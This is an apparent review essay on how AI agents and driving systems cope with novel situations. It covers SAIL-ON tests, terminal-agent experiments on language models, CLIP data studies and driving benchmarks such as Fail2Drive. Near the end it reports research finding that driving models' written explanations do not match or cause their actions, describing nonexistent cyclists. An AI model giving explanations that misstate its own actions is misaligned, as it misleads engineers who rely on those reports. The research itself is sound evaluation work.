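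The zeros come from a planner that the developers supplied with the testbed. It calculates where to release a bird to hit a given target, assuming ordinary gravity and a slingshot on the left. The adapting agents relied on this planner, and their learning could not correct it. An agent that fired at random passed 3% of the upside-down tasks, more than any of the trained agents. The planner's built-in assumptions caused this failure at least as much as the learning method did.

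People correctly detected the change in 96% of trials, after an average of 1.07 tasks. The best automated detector, in a program called Datalab, did so in about 45%. People could also adapt without noticing a change. When the updraught grew stronger in the simplest kind of task, players only had to adjust their aim slightly, and they did equally well whether or not they had noticed the difference.

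A still simpler test shows how slowly an ordinary learner can recover. In *NovGrid* (Balloch, Lin and colleagues, 2022), an agent on a six-by-six grid learned by trial and error to fetch one of two keys, open a door and reach a goal. After 500,000 steps, the experimenters changed which key opened the door. The agent's performance collapsed and took about 300,000 more steps to settle, at a lower level than before. The researchers gave no human comparison, but a person would presumably try the other key.

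Balloch and colleagues also point to changes that make a task easier. If the door is no longer locked, an agent that has stopped exploring may go on fetching the key forever. Its score doesn't drop, so a detector that looks for falling performance will miss the change. The NovPhy detectors looked for shifts in the pass rate, so they would also miss any change that left the pass rate the same.

These results date from 2021 to 2023 and are out of date as a measure of how capable AI systems are. The agents were specialised planners and small neural networks, not large language models.

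### What the builders knew

The builders did not know which change was coming, but they knew the game and knew that every trial would contain a change. In the later phases they also had the list of eight levels. The Monopoly team had no list of possible changes, yet it wrote code to watch for extra dice, extra sides and loaded dice. If the evaluators then altered the dice, the particular alteration was new to the agent, but much of the credit for coping with it belongs to the people who anticipated changes to the dice.

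Detecting a change is also easier when the builder knows one will come than it is in ordinary use. Suppose a detector catches 90% of changes in the game where they occur and raises a false alarm in 1% of ordinary games. At one change per 100 games, about 48% of its alarms are correct, but at one per 10,000, fewer than 1% are. A builder who expects exactly one change per trial can therefore use a detector whose false alarms would make it useless in a system that runs for months without a change.

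To address the concern that developers could anticipate the changes, the programme's evaluators hid both the changes and the methods for generating them. They also used varied domains, so a trick that worked for a team in Monopoly would not help it in Minecraft. Holder and colleagues admit that the secrecy makes it difficult for peer reviewers to verify results, but they consider it essential. The hierarchy also revealed little about the changes, since its "Objects" category covers any new class, attribute or representation of a thing without goals.

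This answer holds only for particular changes, many of which were probably new to the agents' developers. The developers did anticipate the general situation, a sudden and lasting change in a known game, and designed their agents for it. Holder and colleagues themselves write that true open-world tasks are ones that nobody has yet considered, even in simulation.

The NovPhy trials also did not test whether an agent improves from one change to the next. *Challenges evaluation and opportunities for open world learning*, a review by Kejriwal, Kildebeck and colleagues in *Nature Machine Intelligence*, distinguishes weak, semi-strong and strong forms of open-world learning. It argues that a fully developed system should be "antifragile" as well as robust, meaning that, like the immune system, it gets better at handling adverse events by experiencing them. Measuring this would require following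 one agent through a series of different changes, but NovPhy returned each agent to its initial state before every trial.

### Language models and broken assumptions

Researchers have since run injected-novelty experiments on language-model agents. The most detailed of these, *When Successful Strategies Fail* (Singh, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026), tested seven models on jobs that an agent does by typing commands into a computer.

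The AGNI pipeline starts from a job that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 has already completed. The same model examines the successful runs for assumptions missing from the instructions, such as that the agent can save files in a certain folder. AGNI then breaks one of these assumptions, for example by making the folder read-only, without changing the instructions or the grading. It keeps the new version only if the old solution fails, an adapted solution works, and GPT-5.5 solves it in at least one attempt. These checks ensure that the change matters and that the job is still possible.

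On the largest of the three test sets, with 140 pairs of jobs, the average success rate fell from 84.1% on the original versions to 53.4% on the changed ones. On the other two sets it fell from 63.6% to 37.6% and from 56.2% to 39.8%. A high score on the original jobs did not guarantee a small drop. On the largest set, GPT-5.4-mini fell from 94.5% to 61.9%, while Kimi-2.6 fell from 92.7% to 74.7%.

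Singh and colleagues also ran the changed jobs with the change stated in the instructions, but with no advice on what to do about it. They measured how much of the loss this recovered:

recovery = (success when told − success when not told) / (success on the original − success when not told)

A model that scored 90% on the original jobs, 50% on the changed jobs and 80% when told what had changed would have regained 30 of the 40 points it lost, a recovery of 75%. Recovery averaged 71.7% and ranged from 59.2% to 82.1% across the models, so most of the loss came from having to discover and work out the change during the job. The rest remained even when the models knew exactly what was different.

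Noticing something odd was less of an obstacle than diagnosing the cause and adapting to it. GPT-5.5 and Grok-4.20 recognised the change in almost the same share of runs, 80.6% and 80.0%. But GPT-5.5 diagnosed the cause in 78.5% of runs and revised its approach in 77.5%, compared with 55.3% and 47.1% for Grok-4.20. Weaker models more often retried what had already failed.

This seems to conflict with SAIL-ON, where characterising a change brought little benefit. Differences between the tests may explain the conflict. SAIL-ON allowed changes that an agent could get through without adapting, whereas AGNI keeps only changes that break the original solution. SAIL-ON's agents also had to report the type of change in an agreed vocabulary, which isn't the same as working out what to do next. However, the link between diagnosis and success in AGNI is a correlation, and GPT-5.5 did the labelling.

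GPT-5.5's scores may also be too high compared with those of the other six models, because the pipeline discarded every changed job that GPT-5.5 could not solve. The study did not test the strongest systems of late 2026, such as GPT-6 Astra, which may have a smaller gap.

The changes in AGNI are hidden but not very strange. Read-only folders are common, and language models' training data almost certainly includes descriptions of them, but the model gets no warning that the folder in this job is read-only. The change is also in place when the job begins, so it departs from what was typical in the model's training rather than from an environment the model has just been using.

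Other tests change the environment during a run. *From Task Solving to Robust Real-World Adaptation in LLM Agents* (2026) uses a grid game in which hidden "weather" changes how reliably actions work and how fast resources drain. It also changes the agent itself partway through, to imitate a model update or a tool that starts to behave differently. SAIL-ON's list covers only changes in the outside world. In *AdaExploreBench* (2026), hidden rules drift during the run, and the agent has to decide when, what and how much to explore. Current language-model agents had limited success, even though the test excluded changes from one family of rules to another, which the paper leaves for later work.

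Developers can train for this kind of disruption. Singh and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen3-8B, on 8,000 ordinary terminal jobs. Its success rate rose from 36.3% to 56.9% on the original test jobs, but only from 7.1% to 11.1% on the changed ones. When half of the training jobs were changed versions, success on the changed test jobs reached 27.6% to 29.5%. It rose to 37.9% when the model also learned to state the purpose of each step, such as inspecting, diagnosing or revising.

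None of the test jobs had appeared in the practice set, so the model had learned something more general than a list of fixes. On a harder set of jobs, practice with changed versions raised success only from 2.7% to 5.0% at best. AGNI generated the changes in all of these sets, so the experiment does not show whether such practice would help with kinds of changes that AGNI would never produce.

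## What wider training data buys and where it stops

Practice on deliberately altered terminal jobs made Qwen3-8B better at other altered terminal jobs. Developers of driving systems use the same idea on a far larger scale. They can't show a car every scene, but they can widen its training data so that fewer of the scenes it meets are unlike anything in the data. Whether that helps with a scene nobody anticipated depends partly on the method used to add rare scenes to the data, because some methods need a developer to think of the scene first and others don't.

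### Getting rare scenes into the data

The simplest way to widen the training data is to record more driving. A camera records whatever happens in front of it, so the recordings can include events that no engineer would have listed. The developers decide only where and when the cars drive and which recordings to keep.

Rare events are rare in the recordings too, though. Baniodeh, Goel and colleagues trained driving models at Waymo on 5.6 million miles driven by human safety drivers (*Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning*, 2025). Suppose again that there are 10,000 kinds of odd event, each happening once in 100 million miles. A record of 5.6 million miles would contain about 545 of those kinds. Even a record of 200 million miles would lack about 1,350 of them, and most of the kinds it did contain would appear only once or twice.

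An event can also be in the recordings without reaching the model. The models in the Waymo study received each road user as a position, a heading, a speed and the dimensions of a box around it. By choosing these inputs, the engineers had already decided which details about a road user could matter. The woman chasing the duck would probably have been represented as a few slow boxes, without her broom.

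Developers can also search the recordings for unusual cases and train on them more often. Baniodeh and colleagues describe earlier work by Zheng and others, who assembled 30,000 hours of driving from 23 kinds of scenario and found large gains from increasing the share of rare ones. *What Probing Reveals about Autonomous Driving* (2026) cites the same work as evidence that adding rare scenarios is more effective than adding scenarios at random.

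An engineer who searches driving data for "animal on the road" must already have thought of animals. To find scenes she had never imagined, she could instead pull up every moment when a safety driver took over or the model's prediction was badly wrong. But this finds only scenes that trigger the chosen signal, so it would miss an odd event that the car happened to get through smoothly.

In a simulator, developers can use *domain randomisation*, in which the computer draws the weather, the lighting, the number of pedestrians and so on at random from ranges the developers have written down. *What Matters for Scalable and Robust Learning in End-to-End Driving Planners?* (2026) describes a set-up that could produce more than a million combinations of route and scenario. The experimenters sampled 8,000 of these without picking them individually, but all of them were built from elements that people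 had written.

The newest method uses a *world model*, a neural network that has learned from video how scenes look and change. An engineer describes a scene, such as one with an elephant in it, and the model generates what the car's sensors would record there. The engineer has to think of including the elephant, but the model works out how it would look from a moving car, using what it learned from videos she didn't choose.

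### Counting combinations

Suppose a simulator varies twelve factors, such as weather, time of day and road type, and each factor has five values. That makes 5¹², or 244,140,625, different scenes, far too many to check by hand.

Most weaknesses probably don't need twelve things to coincide. A car might fail when a low sun, a wet road and a cyclist come together, whatever the other nine factors are. There are 220 ways to choose three factors out of twelve and 125 ways to set their values, so there are only 27,500 such combinations. Each scene contains 220 of them at once. A scene drawn at random has a 1 in 125 chance of containing any particular one, so after 2,000 random scenes the expected number still missing is

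27,500 × (124/125)²⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.003.

In other words, 2,000 scenes will almost certainly cover every three-way combination. They do much worse when more factors have to coincide:

| Factors that must coincide | Possible combinations | Share covered by 2,000 random scenes |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 27,500 | Practically all |
| 4 | 309,375 | 96% |
| 5 | 2,475,000 | 47% |
| 12 | 244,140,625 | 0.0008% |

Running more scenes does not help with a factor that nobody listed. If the simulator has no animals, running all 244 million scenes would teach the car nothing about ducks. Once someone adds animals as a thirteenth factor with five values, the number of three-way combinations rises only to 35,750, and 2,000 random scenes still cover practically all of them. The hard part is thinking of animals, since adding them takes very little extra computing.

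Covering a combination also doesn't guarantee that a model learns it. In 2,000 scenes, each three-way combination appears about 16 times, which may be too few for a neural network to learn from. And a simulated wet road may not look enough like a real one.

### What more driving data does

The Waymo study is the largest public account of what happens when developers add more driving data. Baniodeh and colleagues trained 84 models of different sizes on up to 447,000 hours of driving. Each model received five seconds of traffic data and predicted what up to eight road users would do over the next eleven seconds.

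Prediction error fell roughly as a power law, meaning that each tenfold increase in computing power cut the error by about the same fraction. But a curve that levels off at a floor fitted the results better. In an invented example, the error starts at 18, the floor is 10, and each tenfold increase halves the gap between them, so the error falls to 14, then 12, then 11. Some of the floor could be real unpredictability, because nobody can know whether a pedestrian will step off the kerb. Baniodeh and colleagues suspect it comes mainly from the limited amount of data, the overlap between training examples and the sparse description of each scene.

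They also found that the best driving model for a given amount of computing was about 50 times smaller than the best language model, and so needed more data for its size. One explanation they offer is that most driving is uninteresting, such as going straight, so a model needs a lot of driving data to learn the less common manoeuvres.

Models that predicted better also drove better in simulation. The researchers adapted the models to follow a route and let them drive for 30 seconds in scenes chosen to be interesting and varied. A run counted as a failure if the car caused a collision or travelled a much longer or shorter distance than the human driver had. Failures fell steadily as computing power increased.

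That scoring makes the human driver the standard, so a car that sensibly waited where the human drove on could fail. The study also didn't remove any kind of event from the training data to test how the models would handle it. It is good evidence that more data and larger models improve driving across varied recorded traffic, but it can't show whether they help with events missing from the recordings.

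Other studies also found that more data helps, but they differ on when the gains run out. *DriveVLA-W0* (2025) summarises work by Naumann and others in which performance rose by about the same amount each time the data grew by a given factor. *What Matters for Scalable and Robust Learning in End-to-End Driving Planners?* compared two kinds of planner on five training sets, each about twice the size of the one before. A planner that outputs a single best path showed diminishing returns. A *diffusion* planner starts from random noise and refines it into a path, which lets it represent several different options. It was slightly worse with little data but kept improving up to the largest set, so diminishing returns can come from the model rather than the data.

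### How often a model has met a thing

Average scores don't show which situations models have become better at handling. This is easier to study in image models, because researchers can search some of their training sets and count how often each thing appears.

*No "Zero-Shot" Without Exponential Data* (Udandarao, Prabhu and colleagues, 2024) did this for 4,029 concepts, mostly objects and activities. The study covered 24 image generators and ten versions of CLIP, a model that learns to match pictures with captions. CLIP can label pictures in categories it was never explicitly trained to recognise, which is called "zero-shot" classification. For each concept, the researchers counted the training examples in which it appeared both in the caption and, according to an automatic tagger, in the picture.

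Performance on a concept rose in a straight line as its frequency rose exponentially. If 1,000 pictures of an animal gave 40% accuracy and 10,000 gave 50%, then reaching 60% would take 100,000. (These numbers are invented, but the pattern held for both kinds of model.)

Udandarao and colleagues tested whether models do better on common concepts only because more of the training pictures closely resemble the test pictures. They removed the 50 million images most similar to the test pictures from a training set of 200 million and trained again. Accuracy dropped considerably, but the straight line remained. It also appeared in models trained on 30 million artificial picture-and-caption pairs with a different mix of common and rare concepts. This second result makes it less likely that models do badly on rare concepts only because those concepts happen to be harder to recognise, but it doesn't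 rule this out.

More than two-thirds of the concepts were extremely rare relative to the size of the training sets. The researchers built a test from 290 of the rarest, including the wormsnake and eggnog, and ran 40 CLIP models on it. The models scored up to 20 percentage points lower on this test than on ImageNet, a standard set of photographs in 1,000 categories. The gap seemed to narrow as models got larger, and all of these models date from 2024 or earlier, so it may be smaller now.

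Collecting pictures from somewhere else would not necessarily help. The training sets differed greatly in size and filtering, yet largely the same concepts were common and rare in each. People post few pictures of wormsnakes, for example, so they are rare in every large collection from the web.

### Removing what resembles the test

Counting familiar examples in the training data can show that familiarity correlates with success. To find out how much of that success depends on those examples, researchers have to remove them and retrain the model. Two experiments on CLIP did this, with very different results.

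Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2023) examined CLIP's surprisingly good results on sketches and other artwork in *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?*. Such pictures are out-of-distribution for models trained on ImageNet's photographs. But CLIP's training data came from the web and contained many of them, including near-copies of 3.1% of the images in one sketch test.

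For each test picture, the researchers found the most similar image in ImageNet, then removed from the training data every web image that was more similar to the test picture than that. For the sketch test, this removed 8.3 million of about 201 million images. Accuracy on sketches fell from 50.2% to 44.8%, a relative loss of 10.8%, compared with 4.8% on a test of mixed artwork. An ordinary ImageNet model with similar accuracy on photographs would have scored about 14% on the sketches, so close matches explained only a small part of CLIP's advantage.

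But removing the closest sketches of dogs leaves sketches of cats, cars and teapots. Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024), in *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization*, went further and removed the whole style. They labelled thousands of pictures by hand as natural images, renditions (sketches, paintings and graphics) or ambiguous, and trained classifiers to sort the rest. The classifiers showed that the pruned training set from the 2023 experiment still contained at least 11 million renditions. The researchers then trained CLIP on 57 million natural images and compared it with models trained on equally large sets that included renditions:

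| Training images (57 million in each case) | Accuracy on natural images (%) | Accuracy on renditions (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Natural images only | 39.7 | 17.8 |
| Random selection from the web | 37.0 | 39.6 |
| Natural images plus 13 million renditions | 39.0 | 40.8 |

Without renditions in the training data, accuracy on renditions fell by more than half, while accuracy on natural images hardly changed. The researchers conclude that web-scale training creates an "illusion" of out-of-distribution generalisation. That is a little strong, because the remaining 17.8% accuracy on renditions is still far better than guessing among hundreds of categories. They also found that a model trained on more natural images needed far fewer renditions to reach a given accuracy on them. Training on natural images therefore did help with renditions, but adding a modest number of renditions helped much more.

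The distinction between scene factors and their combinations helps to explain why the two experiments had such different results. The 2023 experiment removed particular combinations from the training data, such as a dog drawn in a certain way, but left other drawings and plenty of dogs. CLIP still performed well, much as a driving model might handle a new combination of familiar weather and traffic. The 2024 experiment removed drawings altogether, which is closer to training a driving model in a simulator with no animals.

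CLIP's web data included sketches because people post them online, probably not because an engineer added them so that CLIP would recognise them. CLIP's success with sketches is therefore like a car's success with the headlight habit, because in both cases the training covered something that developers need not have foreseen.

### Generated elephants

Waymo (2026) describes a way to bring some of that breadth to driving. Its Waymo World Model starts from Genie 3, a Google DeepMind model trained on a very large and varied collection of videos to generate interactive 3D environments. Waymo trained it further to produce matching camera and lidar data (lidar measures distance with laser pulses). Waymo's example scenes include a tornado, a flooded cul-de-sac with floating furniture, a lion, an elephant and a pedestrian dressed as a T-rex.

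Engineers can control a scene by describing it in words, by placing road users and changing the road layout, or by choosing how the simulated car drives. They can also give the model ordinary dashcam video, which it converts into what Waymo's sensors would have recorded. This option requires the least foresight, since a stranger's video may contain something that nobody at Waymo would have thought to describe.

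Waymo argues that most of the industry's simulation models learn only from driving data a company has collected itself, whereas Genie 3's wider training lets it depict situations Waymo's fleet has never observed. *How Far Can 5,500 Hours of Driving Take You?* (2026) tests the narrower approach by training video generators from scratch on 5,500 hours of driving. The largest model's error came within 3.6% of the value predicted from smaller models, and repeating the same footage helped about as much as fresh footage would have. These results are impressive for generating ordinary traffic, but repeating footage can't add situations it doesn't contain, such as an encounter with an elephant.

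Bloomberg Law's *Waymo Says Genie 3 Simulations Can Help Boost Robotaxi Rollout* (2026) reports that Waymo uses the generated scenes to train its driving technology on unusual scenarios, and Gizmodo reproduced a post in which Google DeepMind gave the same purpose. Waymo writes that simulating the "impossible" prepares its cars for rare situations and makes for a more rigorous safety benchmark. Its announcement gives no measurement of whether the cars drive better as a result, or by how much.

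*FPD-Drive* (2026) describes the use of generated scenes as training data in more detail. The researchers had about 240,000 scenes from public collections and noticed that turns were underrepresented, so they generated another 158,800 scenes, with 60,600 for left turns, 96,400 for right turns and 1,800 for driving straight. People specified the layouts by hand, including the objects and how they interacted. This is a sensible way to fill a known gap, but better turning would be little evidence that a system can handle situations nobody noticed were missing.

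Nobody seems to have published the experiment that would settle the question. Researchers would train two copies of a driving system, only one of them with generated scenes, and compare them on real events of a kind missing from both the driving logs and the generator's training videos. The last condition is difficult to meet with Genie 3 because its training collection is so large that checking it for every relevant event would be a major project. The rendition experiment suggests a workable version, in which researchers could remove all animals from a smaller generator's training videos, train a car on its generated tumbleweeds and falling furniture, and test whether the car handled real animals any better.

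The generator may also get the rare event wrong. If its training videos contain few elephants near traffic, it has to fill in how an elephant reacts to an approaching car, and the driving system will then learn from that generated behavior. Engineers will have trouble checking the simulation because they have few real recordings of such events to compare it with.

### New knowledge or a wider boundary?

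The case for broad pretraining is that it supplies knowledge that driving engineers didn't think to include. CLIP's handling of sketches is an example from outside driving. The Waymo scaling study offers some support from driving itself. Baniodeh and colleagues trained models to predict other road users, leaving out the Waymo car's own movements, and the models could still predict the Waymo car reasonably well. Ten miles of observing others were as useful as two or three miles of demonstrations by a safety driver. All the recordings came from Waymo's own cars, so data from cars outside its fleet might be less useful. Still, the result shows that a model can learn a good deal about driving from road users who aren't trying to teach it.

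Chollet takes the opposite view in his textbook *Deep Learning with Python*, arguing that deep networks can generalise only to "factors of variation that were anticipated during model development" and that appear extensively in the training data. He reasons that a network only fits a curve to its examples, so adding data lets engineers "buy" skill without making the system any better at generalising, as with the lookup table in his 2019 paper. On this view, pretraining on every video in the world would widen the range of situations a system can handle, but it would not help the system with situations outside that range.

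I think Chollet is wrong about anticipation and mostly right about the data. The sketches in CLIP's training set helped whether or not any developer had anticipated them, but without them, accuracy fell by more than half. Udandarao and colleagues also found that performance depended heavily on how often a concept appeared in the training data.

"Just as helpless" is also too strong, given the 17.8% and CLIP's success with new combinations. Chollet believes that novel situations are mostly new arrangements of a fairly small number of familiar elements. If he is right, broad data could be very valuable, because it supplies those elements. He objects that an ordinary trained network can't rearrange them in a new situation, but CLIP evidently did some of this, at least for objects and drawing styles.

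He also limits his criticism to networks that stay fixed after training. By his account, language models grew about 50,000-fold between 2019 and 2025, yet their scores on ARC-AGI-1 without extra reasoning rose only from 0% to about 10%. Scores rose much further once systems began to search, reason or retrain during the test, though practice on similar puzzles probably also contributed.

Moving the boundary may be very useful to a driving company even if Chollet is right. Elephants are rare on American roads but common in videos, so broad pretraining can fill that kind of gap. It will help less with things that are rare in both places, such as a hand signal that only one town's road crews use. Because nobody can list everything in the pretraining videos, the developers may not know whether an event falls inside the boundary until a car encounters it.

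## Driving tests built from rare scenes

Researchers can look for that boundary before a car reaches it on the road by testing driving systems on scenes they believe lie outside the training data. Some tests replay recordings of rare events and compare the path a system plans with paths that people have rated. Others put the system in a simulator, where its steering and braking change what happens next. A third kind shows the system road photographs with something odd in them, and it has to mark the odd part as unfamiliar.

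### Recorded scenes and human ratings

*WOD-E2E* (Xu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) presents 4,021 recordings of rare scenes from Waymo's driving logs. Each lasts 20 seconds and includes video from eight cameras around the car. Waymo released 2,037 of them for training and 479 for validation. The other 1,505 are for testing, and Waymo withholds the last eight seconds of each.

Waymo found the scenes using a combination of hand-written rules, Google's Gemini model and human reviewers. In a trial on 6.4 million miles of logs, the automatic search selected 6,888 miles. Reviewers kept about 30% of those, or 0.03% of the original mileage. The search used 11 categories, including roadworks, cyclists, drivers who cut in, and "foreign object debris", which covers animals and furniture as well as glass and metal. For a category called Spotlight, Waymo had Gemini search for particular unusual objects.

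Raters pick the moment when the car must make a decision. Software proposes up to 64 paths for the next five seconds, and the raters choose three from a varied shortlist. Each chosen path starts with 10 points and loses two for a fault in safety, legality or reaction time, and one for needless braking or inefficiency. The best of the three always scores at least 6.

The *rater feedback score* measures how close the tested system's path comes to one of these. After three seconds, and again after five, the score against each rated path is

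rating × 0.1^max(r − 1, 0),

where r is the system's distance from the path divided by the distance allowed, using the worse of the sideways and lengthways errors. At 11 metres per second or faster, the system may be 1 m to the side after three seconds and 1.8 m after five. (The lengthways allowances are four times as large, and all of them halve at very low speeds.) The test takes the best match at each time, averages the two results, and raises any average below 4 to 4. For example, a system that is 1.2 m to the side of a 10-point path after three seconds and 1.5 m after five gets 6.3 and 10, for a score of about 8.2.

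The six submissions that Xu and colleagues describe in detail scored between 7.54 and 7.99. A model in *Action Emergence from Streaming Intent* (2026) later scored 7.74. Such averages are hard to interpret because a system could average 8 by scoring 8 in every scene, or by scoring 10 in two-thirds of them and the minimum of 4 in the rest.

If a car found a safe way round an obstacle that differed from all three rated paths, it would also get the minimum score of 4, the same as a car that turned the wrong way. This matters most in very strange scenes, where the software that proposes the paths may not produce the best response.

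The timing may also help the system. Raters look for the moment when the recorded car has just begun to react, and the system receives the car's movements over the previous few seconds. If the car had already started braking, the system might continue braking without recognising why.

These scenes are rare in the data, but most are of kinds that developers know about. Waymo's engineers found them largely by searching for things they could name. Outside teams get the category names and about 2,000 training scenes that Waymo selected in the same way. The test set does add some new locations, because some cities appear only there.

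### A familiar road with one thing changed

In an *open-loop* test, a recording plays the same way whatever the tested system would have done. In a *closed-loop* test, the system drives, so a small error can leave the car in a position it has to recover from.

In *Fail2Drive*, Gerstenecker, Geiger and Renz (2026) built a closed-loop test in CARLA, a widely used driving simulator. They objected that CARLA benchmarks usually test models on the kinds of scene the models trained on. Their test has 100 pairs of routes, averaging 219 metres per route. The familiar route in each pair uses standard CARLA content. The altered route has the same road, start, destination and traffic, with one deliberate change.

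The researchers invented 17 types of change to the routes. For example, they replaced pedestrians with animals, put stickers on stop signs, blocked the whole road with hay bales, and put up walls showing a large photograph of a road. To check that the altered routes could be completed, they extended a rule-based program that receives the true position of everything in the simulator. The program completed 95.3% of the altered routes.

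A route counts as a success only if the car finishes without a collision or other serious fault. The *driving score* is more forgiving, because it multiplies the percentage of the route completed by a penalty for each fault. A car that finishes but takes too long over one event scores 100 × 0.7 = 70 points, but the route does not count as a success. Gerstenecker and colleagues also take the harmonic mean of the two measures, which is low if either one is low.

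One comparison uses CARLA's standard roadworks, which block the lane, so the car has to move over. In the altered versions the roadworks still block the lane, but the researchers removed either the main warning sign or the traffic cones. The figures are harmonic means out of 100:

| Model | What the researchers removed | Familiar | Altered |
|---|---|---|---|
| PlanT 2.0 | Cones | 100 | 0 |
| TransFuser++ | Main warning sign | 33.2 | 0 |
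| SimLingo | Main warning sign | 75.7 | 56.1 |

PlanT 2.0 does not have to recognise objects in images, because the simulator supplies their true positions. It had evidently learned to change lanes in response to cones rather than to a blocked lane. The 100 pairs cover 17 types of change, so each type has only about six routes and the exact figures are based on very few drives. But a fall from 100 to 0 after one cue was removed is hard to explain in any other way.

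*AutoAgent0* (2026) adds results for newer models and for a system built around them. In that system, a rule-based checker examines each planned path, and if none passes, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 chooses a recovery manoeuvre from a fixed list. The table shows success rates over all the routes:

| System | Familiar (%) | Altered (%) | Relative change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Orion (contains a language model) | 52.0 | 46.0 | −11.5% |
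| SimLingo (contains a language model) | 79.3 | 55.0 | −30.6% |
| TransFuser++ | 78.5 | 61.1 | −22.2% |
| PlanT 2.0 | 85.0 | 58.0 | −31.8% |
| BridgeDrive | 95.0 | 75.0 | −21.1% |
| BridgeDrive with AutoAgent0 | 95.3 | 85.3 | −10.5% |
| Rule-based program with true positions | 97.0 | 95.3 | −1.8% |

Across the seven learned models in the original study, the success rate fell by an average of 22.8%, or about 15 percentage points. BridgeDrive drives much better than any of those seven, but its success rate falls by about the same proportion when the scene changes. Orion had already failed almost half of the familiar routes, so its small drop doesn't show that it is robust.

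None of the four strongest original models coped with the walls. Across these four, the harmonic mean fell by only 7.2% when the car had to brake for something that looked unfamiliar, by 33.6% when it had to steer around something unfamiliar, and by 53.6% when the scene required behaviour that CARLA training data rarely contains, such as stopping and waiting at a blocked road.

The 53.6% figure probably overstates the effect of novelty. For several of these scenes, including the blocked road, the familiar route is the same road with nothing on it. A model that does worse when hay bales block its way may do so because the task is harder as well as unfamiliar. The roadworks and animal pairs isolate novelty better because both routes require much the same manoeuvre.

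### Photographs with something odd in them

Tests for unknown objects do not involve driving. In *anomaly segmentation*, a system scores every pixel of a road image by how unfamiliar it is. The survey *Out-of-Distribution Segmentation in Autonomous Driving* (2025) gives lost cargo, wildlife and debris as examples of what a car must detect even if its training contained none of them.

Fishyscapes (2019) and SegmentMeIfYouCan (2021) are two of the main image collections, and researchers still use both. Fishyscapes mixes real and synthetic street scenes, and SegmentMeIfYouCan has separate sets for general anomalies and road obstacles. *Spotting the Unexpected (STU)* (2025) introduces a collection that includes lidar data, because earlier tests relied mainly on cameras.

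A common measure of a detector is the share of ordinary pixels it wrongly flags when set to catch 95% of the anomalous ones. Even when this share is low, most of the flagged pixels can be ordinary. If a lost tyre takes up 2,000 of an image's two million pixels, and a detector catches 95% of the tyre but wrongly flags 1% of everything else, fewer than 9% of the pixels it flags belong to the tyre. Researchers therefore usually also report precision, the share of flagged pixels that are anomalous.

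According to *Segmenting Objectiveness and Task-awareness Unknown Region for Autonomous Driving* (2025), existing detectors often mark only part of an unknown object when the object resembles a familiar class. They also flag unusual things that are irrelevant to driving.

An object is unknown only relative to a reference collection, and *Spotting the Unexpected* notes that most tests use Cityscapes, a set of labelled street images. Some newer detectors draw on much broader training data. *Road-Aware Anomaly Segmentation with Query-Guided Polygons and CLIP in Autonomous Driving* (2026) uses CLIP, which learned from captioned web pictures. A sheep in the road is an anomaly relative to Cityscapes, but CLIP has almost certainly trained on many pictures of sheep, so flagging one is weak evidence that the detector would flag something absent from both collections. The developers have also had years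 to study these collections.

A driving system can detect an object and still respond badly to it. On one blocked road in Fail2Drive, TransFuser++ correctly detected a vehicle ahead but still planned to drive on at full speed. In other scenes, it misjudged the orientation of a badly parked car but still steered around it. *AutoAgent0* gives a rough measure of how much perception matters by replacing the detected scene with the simulator's true one. With a model called SparseDriveV2, this raised the success rate from 83.4% to 90.3%, so about one route in ten still failed even with perfect information about what was there.

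### Do models that reason in language do better?

Many newer driving models contain a language model, which can describe the scene or reason in words before the system outputs a path. Their developers hope that general knowledge from text and pictures will help in situations the driving data doesn't cover.

The three submissions that reason in words had mixed results on Waymo's recorded scenes. Waymo scored the submissions itself, using ratings it had not released. Poutine got 7.99, the best of the six, HMVLM got 7.74, and AutoVLA got 7.56, lower than both diffusion planners. Xu and colleagues attribute much of the difference between Poutine and AutoVLA to training. AutoVLA's training rewarded closeness to the path the recorded car took, while Poutine's rewarded a high rater feedback score, so part of Poutine's lead comes from training on the test's own measure.

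On Fail2Drive, SimLingo slightly outperformed TransFuser++ on familiar routes but did worse on altered ones. Gerstenecker and colleagues, who ran the tests, conclude that language pretraining doesn't necessarily help with generalisation. There is little reason to suspect them of bias against SimLingo, because its lead author, Renz, is one of them. But the comparison can't isolate the effect of language, because SimLingo has only a single camera and TransFuser++ also has lidar.

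A general-purpose language model seems more useful as a second opinion. With SparseDriveV2 as the driver, *AutoAgent0* reports 74.0% success when the system just brakes cautiously after rejecting a path, 73.0% when it chooses a recovery manoeuvre at random, and 77.0% when Opus 5 chooses one. Success reached 83.4% when Opus 5 could also revise its choice after the checker rejected it. These decisions take on the order of seconds, which is a long time in traffic, but the simulator does not have to run in real time.

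### Whether the explanations match the driving

Models that reason in words offer another possible kind of evidence, but recent experiments give reasons to doubt it. If a car brakes and its software outputs "unknown animal ahead", an engineer might be wrong to take that as proof that the software recognised something new.

In one type of Fail2Drive scene, a group of pedestrians walks along the car's lane. SimLingo's harmonic mean fell from 98.5 on the empty road to 19.7, and it collided in 87% of cases. Its text often described a car or cyclist ahead that did not exist. SimLingo still planned to slow down, so someone who checked only whether "following the cyclist" matched a lower speed could have marked the explanation as consistent.

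*CausalDriveBench* (2026) tests whether a model's written reasoning influences its driving. The experimenters replaced the reasoning with instructions to brake hard, turn or accelerate, while keeping the scene the same. Two driving models, AlpaMayo-1.5 and OpenREAD, planned nearly identical paths each time, as long as they had the camera images or the car's recent motion. The instructions influenced OpenREAD slightly once the experimenters removed the images, and had no measurable effect on AlpaMayo-1.5 in any condition.

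An explanation could still be accurate without causing the action, since the same images might produce both. *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals* (2026) checks this more directly by taking scenes in which a model writes that it will go left or right and comparing the stated direction with where the planned path ends. The stated direction did not reliably predict the path.

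Developers sometimes report better agreement for their own models. In *dVLM-AD* (2025), the objects the model named matched its explanations in almost 99% of cases. But overall consistency was lower on Waymo's rare scenes than on nuScenes, an older collection with simpler traffic, so the explanations were less dependable where engineers would most want them.

### What happens once the scenes are public

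Fail2Drive's rules forbid training on its routes, scene definitions or new objects. They allow pretraining on other data, because nobody can trace everything a large model was trained on. Engineers can still study the published scenes and write software that handles them better.

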